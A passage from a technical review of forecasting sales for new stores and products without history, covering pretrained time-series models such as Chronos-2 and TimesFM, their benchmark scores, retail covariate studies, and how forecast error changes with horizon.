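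*Knowledge transfer with weighted adversarial network for cold-start store site recommendation* addresses how a chain can choose sites in a city where it has no stores. The method trains one network to produce location features from which a second network cannot identify the city. It gives more weight to the locations that seem most transferable from cities where the chain already has stores. It outperformed several other models on real data. Making the features similar across cities does not show how much customers in the new city spend, but a chain can rank sites within the city without knowing that.

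## Benchmarks of large pretrained forecasting models

The methods described so far train on sales from related stores, products or markets. A chain could instead download a forecasting model already pretrained on mostly unrelated series. Benchmarks for these models measure how accurately a model continues a series that it did not train on. The tests are "zero-shot" only in the weaker sense, because the model receives the series' past values as input. A new store has no past sales, so the scores do not measure how accurate its first forecast would be.

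### From N-BEATS to current models

In 2020, Oreshkin and colleagues trained N-BEATS, a neural network that forecasts from a window of past values, on one collection of series and applied it to others without retraining. *Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2025) lists this work among early studies that demonstrated limited transfer between data sets.

Researchers then tried language models. LLMTime (2023) writes past values as strings of digits and has a language model continue the text. It relies on what the model learned from text, whereas later models such as Chronos and TimesFM learned from time series, as Kong, Liu and colleagues point out in *Tracing the Evidence Behind Zero-Shot Time-Series Forecasting* (2026).

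Most of these later models accept only a single series, so they cannot use a planned promotion or the sales of a neighbouring store. In *t0*, Meyer, Sole and colleagues (2026) list Chronos-2, TiRex-2 and TimesFM-3.0 among the newer models that can use covariates. Their own t0 models can use them too.

### How Chronos-2 makes a forecast

Chronos-2 comes from Amazon and has 120 million parameters, few enough to run on an ordinary laptop. Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2026), in *Chronos-2*, an expanded version of the 2025 report, describe the calculation in detail. It begins by putting every series on a common scale. The model computes the mean *μ* and the standard deviation *σ* of the series' own past values and converts each value *y* to

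$$z = \sinh^{-1}\!\left(\frac{y-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

The inverse hyperbolic sine barely changes small values and compresses large ones, much as a logarithm would, so a few extreme days do not dominate. The remaining steps are:

1. The model cuts the series into patches of 16 consecutive values. Two years of daily sales make 46 patches, with zeros filling the gap in the first one. A small network turns each patch into a vector, using the 16 values, their positions in time and a mask that marks missing values.
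2. A time attention layer updates each patch's vector using the other patches of the same series. Last December's sales can in this way influence the forecast for this December.
3. A group attention layer updates each patch's vector using the patches of other series at the same point in time. The user decides which series form a group. It may contain several stores, or one store's sales together with its prices and promotions.
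4. After several rounds of both kinds of attention, the model produces 21 quantiles for each future day, from 1% to 99%.
5. The model returns each quantile to the original scale with *ŷ* = *μ* + *σ* sinh(*ẑ*), where *ẑ* is the network's output.

Suppose a branch sells 400 meals a day on average, with a standard deviation of 100, and 600 on Saturdays. Saturday sales are two standard deviations above the mean, so *z* is about 1.44. A smaller branch has the same sales pattern, but with a mean of 150 and a standard deviation of 37.5. Its Saturday sales also give a *z* of about 1.44, which the last step converts to 225 meals. The network can therefore use the same pattern for both branches, while the level comes from each branch's own history.

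### An empty history

A branch that has not opened has no sales values from which to calculate *μ* and *σ*, so neither the first step nor the last one works for its sales. Software could substitute a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but the forecast would then be unrelated to the size of the branch. A network output between −2 and 2 would become a forecast between −3.6 and 3.6 meals. One day of sales is not enough either, because the standard deviation of a single value is zero.

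The planner can still give the model a year of sales from the chain's other branches and mark the new branch's values as missing. Group attention would then let the model use the other branches' patterns to forecast the new branch's sales. The forecast might well have a sensible shape, but the network could not predict the level of sales because the model scales every series before the attention layers. Two branches with the same sales pattern therefore give the network identical inputs, even if one sells ten times as much as the other.

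To get a usable forecast, the planner would have to replace *μ* and *σ* with estimates, based for example on the number of seats. With an estimated mean of 250 and standard deviation of 62.5, an output of 1.44 becomes 375 meals. RAID, which forecasts from product descriptions, divides the work in the same way.

Chronos-2 cannot make those estimates because it does not accept fixed attributes. Entering the floor area as a covariate with the same value every day would not help, since the model subtracts the covariate's mean, which leaves zero. Ansari and colleagues call fixed attributes vital for "extreme *cold-start* scenarios" and leave them to future work. Their example is a river with no gauge, where the forecaster has only the weather and the properties of the basin. Meyer and colleagues also leave fixed attributes to future work, and t0, like Chronos-2, scales its forecasts by the target's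 past mean and standard deviation.

In 2025, Ansari and colleagues named cold start as a use of grouping, but they meant groups in which some or all series have short histories. Grouping gave a modest gain on Chronos-Bench-II, a set of 27 forecasting tasks whose histories average fewer than 300 values. A version of Chronos-2 trained with group attention had errors 25.0% below those of the seasonal naive baseline, against 23.4% for a version trained without it. However, 300 daily values would be a very long history for a new shop. Chronos-2 does not share information across separate series by default, and Ansari and colleagues warn that doing so can make forecasts worse when the series are unrelated.

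The 2026 paper reports no test with an empty history. The closest test described here is the earlier one by Arunkumar and colleagues, in which pretrained models given a single past value did worse than LightGBM trained on attributes alone.

A direct test would be fairly easy to run on the ten Walmart stores in M5. The researcher would mark one store's past sales as missing, group that store with the other nine, and rescale the model's forecast to a level estimated from those nine. The baseline would be the plain average of the nine stores' scaled sales, rescaled to the same level. Because both forecasts would use the same level, any advantage over the baseline would come from better predicting the pattern of sales over time.

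### Scores on fev-bench and GIFT-Eval

Two benchmarks dominate this field. fev-bench has 100 tasks from areas such as energy, retail, economics and health, and 68 of them involve several related series or covariates. GIFT-Eval has 97 tasks, mostly with single series, and concentrates on frequent measurements and long horizons. Both compare a model's error *E* with that of the seasonal naive baseline on each of *R* tasks. The skill score is

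$$S = 1 - \left(\prod_{r=1}^{R}\frac{E_r}{E_r^{\text{naive}}}\right)^{1/R}$$

A skill of 35% means that the model's error is typically 35% lower than the baseline's. The next table gives the 2026 paper's scores in per cent. "Point" is the score for single forecasts, measured by MASE, and "range" is the score for the whole set of quantiles.

| Model | fev-bench, point | fev-bench, range | GIFT-Eval, point | GIFT-Eval, range |
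|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 35.5 | 47.3 | 30.2 | 51.4 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 30.3 | 42.3 | 29.5 | 51.0 |
| TiRex | 30.0 | 42.6 | 27.6 | 50.2 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 23.7 | 23.0 | – | – |
| Temporal Fusion Transformer | 20.5 | 32.2 | 8.5 | 39.5 |
| AutoARIMA | 11.2 | 20.6 | −7.4 | 8.8 |
| Seasonal naive | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first three models had no training on the benchmark tasks, while the next three trained on each task's own data. So for a series with historical data, a good pretrained model is now usually a better choice than a model fitted to the task, at least on average across many fields. Chronos-2's lead over TimesFM-2.5 on GIFT-Eval is not statistically significant.

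The table leaves out several newer models. In September 2026, Meyer and colleagues reported that t0-beta, the larger of their two models, ranked third on both benchmarks among the zero-shot models they compared. Its error on GIFT-Eval corresponds to a skill of about 31% for points and 53% for ranges, slightly above Chronos-2. On fev-bench its skill was 46.7%, two percentage points behind the leader. The leader's skill of about 48.7% is a little above Chronos-2's 47.3% for ranges, assuming both papers use the same version of the score.

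These figures do not give an expected error for a new store, which has no sales history. The model and the baseline both estimate the target's level from its history, and the skill score measures how much better the model uses that history than the baseline does.

### Test data in the training collection

Benchmark scores can also be too high because a model was trained on the test data. Most developers train on public collections of series, and the benchmarks also consist largely of public series. *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* names this overlap as a possible cause of inflated scores. A store that has not opened has no sales data to train on, so any accuracy gained from the overlap would not carry over to a real launch.

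For Chronos-2, leakage is unlikely to explain much of the result. None of the 23 entries in its list of real training data is labeled retail, and the list does not include M5, Favorita or Rossmann. Ansari and colleagues also trained a version entirely on artificial series, which cannot contain any test data. After the first of two training stages, this version had a point skill of 32.9% on fev-bench, compared with 35.2% for the version trained on both real and artificial data and 28.9% for one trained only on real data.

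The generator of the artificial series combines random trends, cycles and noise, and it links series at random, so that one may follow another after a delay. These series contain no facts about restaurants or shops, but a model trained on them can still forecast well, presumably because it has learned general ways of continuing a pattern from its past. That ability is of little use when there is no past to continue. By contrast, the parameters of a model trained on a chain's other branches can hold the chain's typical weekday pattern and response to promotions.

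*Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability* tested six pretrained models on two recent series from outside the known training collections: vehicle counts at a road junction in Romania, and hourly electricity use in Poland during 2024 and 2025. When forecasting electricity use 12 hours ahead, Chronos-2, TiRex and Sundial had a symmetric percentage error of about 4%, compared with 14% for an ARIMA model and 13% for a running average. When forecasting traffic ten seconds ahead, TimesFM and Chronos-2 had an error of 17%, compared with 22% for ARIMA.

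The models clearly work on series they have not seen, but the size of their lead on electricity is partly due to weak baselines. Electricity use follows a strong daily and weekly cycle, yet the study compared the models only with ARIMA, a running average and a random walk, not with a seasonal naive forecast. The study contains no sales data, and every test gave the models some history. Accuracy fell when that history was shorter. Chronos-2's error for electricity a day ahead was 4.4% with 624 hours of history and 6.7% with 120. The paper recommends such models for new retail products with limited historical data, but none of its tests came close to that case.

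Kong and colleagues propose reporting every "zero-shot" score with a list of what the model could use, including its training data, the target's history, covariates and any series it looked up while forecasting. They would also group benchmark results by the information allowed. The strictest group would permit only the target's history and a declared pretrained model. Forecasts for a new store would not fit in that group because the store has no history. They would need a separate group in which the history is empty and the model may use store attributes and other stores' sales.

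### Retail sales with and without covariates

The retail tasks in fev-bench include M5, Favorita and Rossmann, along with daily data for 817 restaurant series. Ansari and colleagues do not report a separate score for retail. They plot one retail example, in which Chronos-2 gets the level right from sales history alone but misses the changes caused by promotions and holidays. With covariates, the forecast follows those changes closely. The example is consistent with the split between level and daily shape.

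The histories in these tasks are long. A typical Rossmann series has 942 days, and even the monthly task for Favorita transactions has 54 months. The Rossmann data also include ten fixed attributes per store, but Chronos-2 does not use them.

Meyer and colleagues found that, across all fields, covariates known in advance raised the skill of t0-alpha, their smaller model, by 6.3 percentage points on the 30 tasks that had them. The gain was 2.7 points on tasks whose covariates were known only for the past. A retailer usually knows its planned prices and promotions before a launch, so they belong to the first group.

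The best separate figures for retail come from Iyer and Dabbeeru, who tested three pretrained models, though not Chronos-2, on nine data sets from four retailers. Six of the data sets are product categories at one American chain, Dominick's. The forecasts covered the next eight weeks or 28 days. The score below, where lower is better, is a root mean squared error scaled by how much sales usually change from one period to the next. It gives more weight to larger sellers and is averaged across levels, from single products up to the whole chain.

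| Data set | Seasonal naive | Chronos-Bolt, history only | TimesFM, history only | TimesFM with prices and promotions | LightGBM trained on the retailer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painkillers | 1.374 | 0.846 | 0.804 | 0.723 | 0.702 |
| Bottled juice | 1.279 | 0.802 | 0.791 | 0.673 | 0.581 |
| Cheese | 1.187 | 0.765 | 0.727 | 0.612 | 0.532 |
| Frozen meals | 0.677 | 0.569 | 0.529 | 0.476 | 0.338 |
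| Soft drinks | 1.001 | 0.976 | 0.909 | 0.770 | 0.680 |
| Snack crackers | 1.399 | 2.316 | 1.079 | 0.855 | 0.778 |
| Breakfast items | 1.038 | 0.722 | 0.691 | 0.482 | 0.494 |
| M5 | 1.146 | 1.184 | 0.964 | 0.982 | 0.697 |
| Favorita | 0.662 | 0.595 | 0.518 | 0.501 | 0.448 |

With history alone, TimesFM beat the seasonal naive baseline on all nine data sets, and its error was typically 28% lower. Adding the retailer's plans for prices, promotions and events made its error 38% lower than the baseline's. LightGBM, which was trained on the retailer's own records and also used the plans, had 46% lower error than the baseline. The plans helped TimesFM on every data set except M5, where prices matter little. Setting every M5 price to its regular value increased LightGBM's error by only 0.001.

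TimesFM's covariate method estimates the effect of prices from the retailer's data, not from pretraining. It first fits a linear model of sales on prices and promotions, in groups of up to 2,048 series, and the pretrained network then forecasts the residuals. The linear model could be useful for a new store because its coefficients can come from existing stores, but the pretrained network still needs the new store's own sales history.

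A pretrained model might have trained on some of these data, because they are all public and the Dominick's records end in 1997. This leakage would inflate its score, but LightGBM still did better on eight of the nine data sets, so accounting for leakage would not change the ranking much.

A pretrained model can also fail on retail data. Timestral, which the French company Mistral released in October 2026, had an error of 13.892 on painkillers when it received the planned prices and promotions, ten times that of the seasonal naive baseline. Iyer and Dabbeeru had decided in advance to use the mean of each model's predicted distribution as its forecast, and a few extremely high quantiles pulled Timestral's mean far upwards. The median would avoid this, but if a product sells on fewer than half of all days, its median forecast can be zero every day, and adding up such forecasts gives a total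 that is much too low. In M5, about 56% of the daily figures for single products and stores are zero.

The comparison with LightGBM is the most relevant for a chain planning a new branch. The main advantage of a pretrained model is that it needs no training data, but a chain with several established branches already has plenty. A pretrained model may still be useful when combined with others. Adding TimesFM to the average of the forecasts from LightGBM and the neural network that Iyer and Dabbeeru trained on the retailers' data improved accuracy for individual products and stores on six of the nine data sets.

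### Series with only a few weeks of sales

Iyer and Dabbeeru also scored series whose first sale was less than 26 weeks before the forecast. They did this only for LightGBM, their own neural network and the average of the two, so the results do not show how well the pretrained models forecast sales of new products.

Errors were much higher for recent series. On M5, the average of the two models had an error of 0.907 for recent series and 0.658 for all series. On frozen meals, the errors were 1.336 and 0.332. Part of the difference comes from the scaled error measure, because a short record gives an unreliable estimate of how much sales usually vary, and errors cancel out less across the smaller number of recent series.

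The neural network had a lower error than LightGBM on recent series in seven of the nine data sets. It forecasts from whatever recent sales exist, so it resembles a pretrained model more than LightGBM does. Pretrained models might also do relatively well on recent series, but this is a guess until someone scores them on those series separately. The researchers did not test products with no sales and say that such launches need a separate test.

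Ansari and colleagues report that Chronos-2 becomes less accurate with fewer than about ten observations. If a chain's new restaurant records daily sales, it will have that many in its second week, and the chain could then reasonably try a pretrained model alongside its own. A retailer that forecasts weekly sales has to wait about ten weeks.

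## Accuracy against baselines at short and long horizons

Recent sales are most useful for forecasting the next few days. If a branch has been busy all week because of warm weather, it will probably be busy tomorrow, but this week's sales are little help in forecasting a Tuesday eight months away. A method that uses recent sales should therefore become less accurate as the horizon lengthens. A zero-history forecast doesn't use recent sales, so the accuracy gap between the two should be smaller at long horizons than at short ones.

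### How far the gap can narrow

The lognormal model from earlier gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. Suppose that branches differ in their lasting level with a standard deviation of 0.5, as before. Busy and quiet spells add a standard deviation of 0.2, and 90% of a spell's effect carries over from one day to the next. Daily noise adds 0.1. A forecaster with a full sales record knows the branch's level and its current spell, so the variance of the logarithmic error *h* days ahead is

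$$0.2^2\,(1-0.9^{2h}) + 0.1^2$$

A forecaster with no sales record faces the full 0.2² + 0.1² at every horizon, plus 0.5² if the level is unknown. The table gives the expected percentage error for a single day, assuming the shape is forecast perfectly.

| Forecast for | Full sales record | No record, level known | No record, level unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomorrow | 11% | 18% | 48% |
| One week ahead | 16% | 18% | 48% |
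| Four weeks ahead | 18% | 18% | 48% |

If the planner has estimated the branch's sales level correctly, within a month the zero-history forecast is as accurate as one based on a full sales record. If not, its disadvantage narrows only from 37 percentage points to 30, because knowing the branch's level still helps long after the warm spell has ended. Levels drift as competitors open and neighbourhoods change. If a year of drift has a standard deviation of 0.2, the error with a full record rises to 25% at twelve months, about half the 48% error without one.

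The seasonal naive baseline, by contrast, does not get worse between January and December, because it forecasts each day of the coming year using the figure from exactly one year earlier. In this example its error is 31% throughout, because it repeats last year's noise and spells and misses a year of drift. A zero-history forecast therefore does not improve relative to this baseline just because the horizon is longer.

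The first weeks after an opening are often unusual, which complicates this argument. Suppose a branch starts at 60% of its eventual sales and builds up steadily over six months. A model trained on established branches would forecast 67% too much on the first day and 25% too much after three months, even if it predicted the eventual level exactly. If curiosity instead lifts the first week's sales to 140% of the eventual level, the same forecast is 29% too low. In both cases, the zero-history forecast improves with the horizon because sales approach their eventual level, not because of any information about recent sales. A chain that has kept the early records of its other branches can use them to correct for these opening effects.

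### The restaurant study over one, six and twelve months

Hirt and colleagues scored their restaurant forecasts over three overlapping periods, all starting on 1 January 2017. The models trained on one year of each branch's own sales had an average MAPE of 12.6% over one month, 21.8% over six months and 34.1% over twelve. If every day counts equally, the error was about 24% from February to June and 46% from July to December, so accuracy fell more steeply than it appears from the published averages.

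Prophet's accuracy probably fell because it was extending a trend and a yearly pattern estimated from a single year. This is not quite the fall expected from the argument, because Prophet does not use last week's sales as an input.

Models transferred unchanged from the best source for each branch beat the seasonal naive baseline at three of the six branches over six months and at two over twelve months. The paper also gives some direct comparisons for branches 2 and 6. The table shows how much lower the best transferred model's error was.

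| Branch | Compared with | Over six months | Over twelve months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Seasonal naive baseline | 55% | 37% |
| 2 | Own model, one year | 32% | 36% |
| 2 | Own model, all years | 25% | 32% |
| 6 | Own model, one year | 5% | 29% |

As the period lengthened, the transferred models became more accurate relative to the branches' own models, while branch 2's own model became less accurate relative to the baseline. One would expect this if the branches' own models lose accuracy over time and the baseline does not.

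This evidence is still weak. Every forecast starts in January, so a longer horizon always reaches a later season, and a model that misses the summer peak will appear to get worse because the horizon is longer. The periods overlap, and the change from three branches to two reflects a different result at only one branch. Hirt and colleagues also chose the sources in hindsight. They report no one-month results for the transferred models, although a lack of recent sales should reduce accuracy most at that horizon.

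A better test would start a new forecast in every month of the year. July would then have forecasts made one month and seven months ahead, and the difference between their errors would come from the horizon alone.

### The horizon a model was trained for

Some models also have a fixed horizon. N-BEATS, the network from the early transfer studies, produces a set number of future values at once. Chatigny, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Forecasting at Scale*, trained it on 100,000 series from the M4 forecasting competition and applied it to other collections without retraining, using each target series' past values as input.

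The monthly M4 models forecast 18 months ahead, but the test required 24-month forecasts for the monthly tourism series, so the researchers appended the model's forecast to each series and ran the model again to get the remaining six months. Across all the yearly, quarterly and monthly tourism series, the MAPE was 24.1%, hardly better than the 24.8% of a seasonal naive forecast. When the researchers trained the models for the same horizons as the tourism series, the MAPE fell to 20.2%. Training for longer and on more of each series' past reduced it to 18.9%.

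Chatigny and colleagues conclude, mainly from the tourism data, that the training horizon should be at least as long as the target horizon. But matching the horizons also changed the yearly models, whose original horizon was already long enough, so the average does not isolate the effect on the monthly series. On electricity use and road traffic, the models with matched horizons were slightly less accurate than the originals.

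The advice probably applies to launches too. Skenderi and colleagues trained all their fashion models to forecast twelve weeks, even though their main score covers only six, because this gave the best results for every method. Training this way requires source products with at least twelve weeks of sales.

A model that forecasts one week at a time can cover any horizon by using its own forecasts as input, but an error in week 1 can then affect every later week. Zhou and colleagues prove a limit on these errors for their life-cycle model. The limit depends on a number *κ*, which measures how strongly an error in one week carries over into later ones. If *κ* is below 1, the limit is the same for every week of the horizon and is proportional to 1/(1 − *κ*), so errors can grow to at most twice their original size when *κ* = 0.5 and five times their original size when *κ* = 0.8. If *κ* is 1 or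 above, the proof gives no limit.

### Benchmarks by horizon, with history supplied

The large benchmarks report results by horizon, but only for models that receive the target series' history. GIFT-Eval has 55 short tasks of about 30 steps, 21 medium tasks of about 500, and 21 long tasks of 720 to 900. *HART* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares pretrained models on GIFT-Eval and on a newer benchmark, TIME, whose short, medium and long tasks average 30, 122 and 367 steps. The table gives each model's error divided by that of the seasonal naive baseline, so lower is better and 1 means no improvement over the baseline.

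| Model (history supplied) | GIFT-Eval, short | Medium | Long | TIME, short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toto-2.0-1B | 0.671 | 0.724 | 0.754 | 0.595 | 0.700 | 0.706 |
| HART | 0.689 | 0.727 | 0.752 | 0.618 | 0.716 | 0.723 |
| TiRex | 0.685 | 0.750 | 0.767 | 0.617 | 0.759 | 0.761 |
| TimesFM-2.0 | 0.704 | 0.810 | 0.860 | 0.652 | 0.791 | 0.797 |
| TempoPFN | 0.727 | 0.840 | 0.912 | – | – | – |

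Every model's lead over the baseline is smaller on long tasks than on short ones. *A Foundation Model for Instruction-Conditioned In-Context Time Series Tasks* (Saha and Shmakov, 2026) reports that classical statistical methods, which fit each series separately, fall behind the most at longer horizons.

Accuracy at different horizons also depends on the model's design. A recurrent network updates its memory at every step, but it has no new observations to add during the forecast period. Lin and colleagues suggest that its memory of the past can then fade, pulling the forecast towards the series' average. Their HART model alternates recurrent layers with attention layers, which have direct access to the history. HART and a purely recurrent network both scored 0.689 on GIFT-Eval's short tasks, but HART did better on the long ones, scoring 0.752 against 0.770 (lower is better). Meyer and colleagues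 found that their t0-alpha ranked 12th of 17 models on the short tasks, 9th on the medium ones and 6th on the long ones. They attribute its higher rank at longer horizons to its ability to forecast up to 1,024 steps in a single pass.

These figures are of limited use to a retailer. The 21 long tasks cover subjects such as electricity, solar power, traffic and computer servers, and none is a sales series. Their data are hourly or more frequent, so even 900 steps cover less than six weeks. The daily and weekly sales series that *Reverso* (2026) lists are both short tasks.

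The groups also contain different data sets, so part of the apparent effect of horizon may come from the choice of series. On electricity use measured every 15 minutes, Reverso, a small pretrained model, had its highest error at the short horizon, with a MASE of 1.00, compared with 0.83 at the medium horizon and 0.88 at the long one.

The effect is modest even at face value. Toto's error is 33% below the baseline's on short tasks and 25% below on long ones. If a zero-history forecast had the same error relative to the baseline on both, its error relative to Toto's would fall by only about 11% from short to long tasks, which would not make up for forecasting sales at twice the right level.

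### Launch forecasts at different horizons

A direct test of the argument would make one forecast before launch, leave it unchanged, and report the error for each week. Most tests that follow products or stores through their first months instead update the model with sales data as they arrive. In the bakery study, for example, the advantage of transfer faded because the new product's sales history grew, so the result is not evidence about the effect of horizon.

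Zhou and colleagues report errors for two horizons, though they also update their forecasts as sales come in. For Intel processors, their method's error was 37% higher 9–16 weeks ahead than 1–8 weeks ahead. The increase was 38% for TiGo-ETS, the strongest baseline, but only 14% for the Bass model, which was the least accurate at both horizons. The larger percentage increases for the more accurate methods are consistent with part of their advantage coming from recent sales.

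Skenderi and colleagues' forecasts for fashion launches come closest to the right test, because they used no sales of the new product and were not updated. The researchers measured the WAPE over the first 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 12 weeks. For most methods it was lowest over six weeks, so the first weeks were harder to forecast than the weeks just after. Every method became less accurate after six weeks. Nunalie, the fashion company, does not reorder or withdraw products in the first six weeks, and the researchers attribute the later errors to restocking and discounts, which their models did not include.

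The error of a zero-history forecast therefore depends on the stage of the launch and on what the company does, whereas it was constant in the simple model above. A planner who already knows the date of a discount could give it to the model as a covariate, which might remove some of the later errors.

The same study also tested how much accuracy a retailer loses by forecasting earlier. Companies place their first orders about two months before the season, when less search data is available. With 28 weeks of Google searches instead of 52, the full model's WAPE over the first six weeks of sales rose from 55.2% to 56.8%. The average of similar products stayed at 59.8% because it does not use searches. The loss from forecasting earlier was small, but the test did not account for similar products whose own sales might still be incomplete at the earlier date.

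### Season totals and single weeks

The size of a first order depends on total sales over a season, and this total is often easier to forecast than sales in each week. Suppose a planner forecasts 100 units in each of four weeks and the product sells 80, 120, 90 and 110. The weekly WAPE is 15%, but the errors cancel, so the forecast total of 400 is exactly right.

Errors of level do not cancel. If the forecast is 200 units in each week, it is too high every time, and the error in the total is 100%. In general,

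$$\Bigl|\sum_t (y_t-\hat y_t)\Bigr| \;\le\; \sum_t |y_t-\hat y_t|$$

and the two sides are equal when all the errors have the same sign. Let *δ* be the typical relative error in the level and *τ* the typical error that is peculiar to one week. If weekly sales are roughly equal and the weekly errors are independent, the typical relative error in a total over *n* weeks is

$$\sqrt{\delta^2 + \frac{\tau^2}{n}}$$

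The table uses *τ* = 0.3.

| Period | Level known (*δ* = 0) | Level uncertain (*δ* = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 30% | 50% |
| 6 weeks | 12% | 42% |
| 26 weeks | 6% | 40% |

An established store is close to the middle column, where forecasting a half-year total instead of one week cuts the error by four-fifths. A new store is closer to the right-hand column, where the reduction is only a fifth. For example, Amazon's forecasts for products entering new countries had a WAPE of about 80%, even though they were for full-year totals, which leave plenty of time for weekly errors to cancel.

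Researchers could measure how much of a forecast's error is lasting by reporting the error in total sales next to the sum of the absolute weekly errors. If the two are nearly equal in size for each product, almost all the weekly errors have the same sign, and the forecast's level is probably wrong. Skenderi and colleagues report both kinds of error, but, as noted earlier, their figures are inconsistent.

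They also report a tracking signal, which divides the sum of the signed errors by the average absolute error. Over six weeks, it would be 6 for a product whose forecast was too low every week and −6 for one whose forecast was always too high. The full model scored 0.41 and the average of similar products −0.88, so neither had much overall bias. If these scores are averages over products, as they appear to be, a score near zero can hide large errors in the level of individual forecasts, because those that are too high offset those that are too low. This offsetting helps a warehouse plan its total space, but it doesn't help a shop decide how much of each product to order.

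Adding up stores has a similar effect. The footwear retailer in *An Exponential Factorization Machine with Percentage Error Minimization to Retail Sales Forecasting* forecasts sales of each new item for each store and for the whole chain, and uses the chain forecast to decide how much to buy. Errors for individual stores partly cancel in the chain forecast, but if the planner misjudges a shoe's popularity, the forecast is wrong in the same direction at every store.
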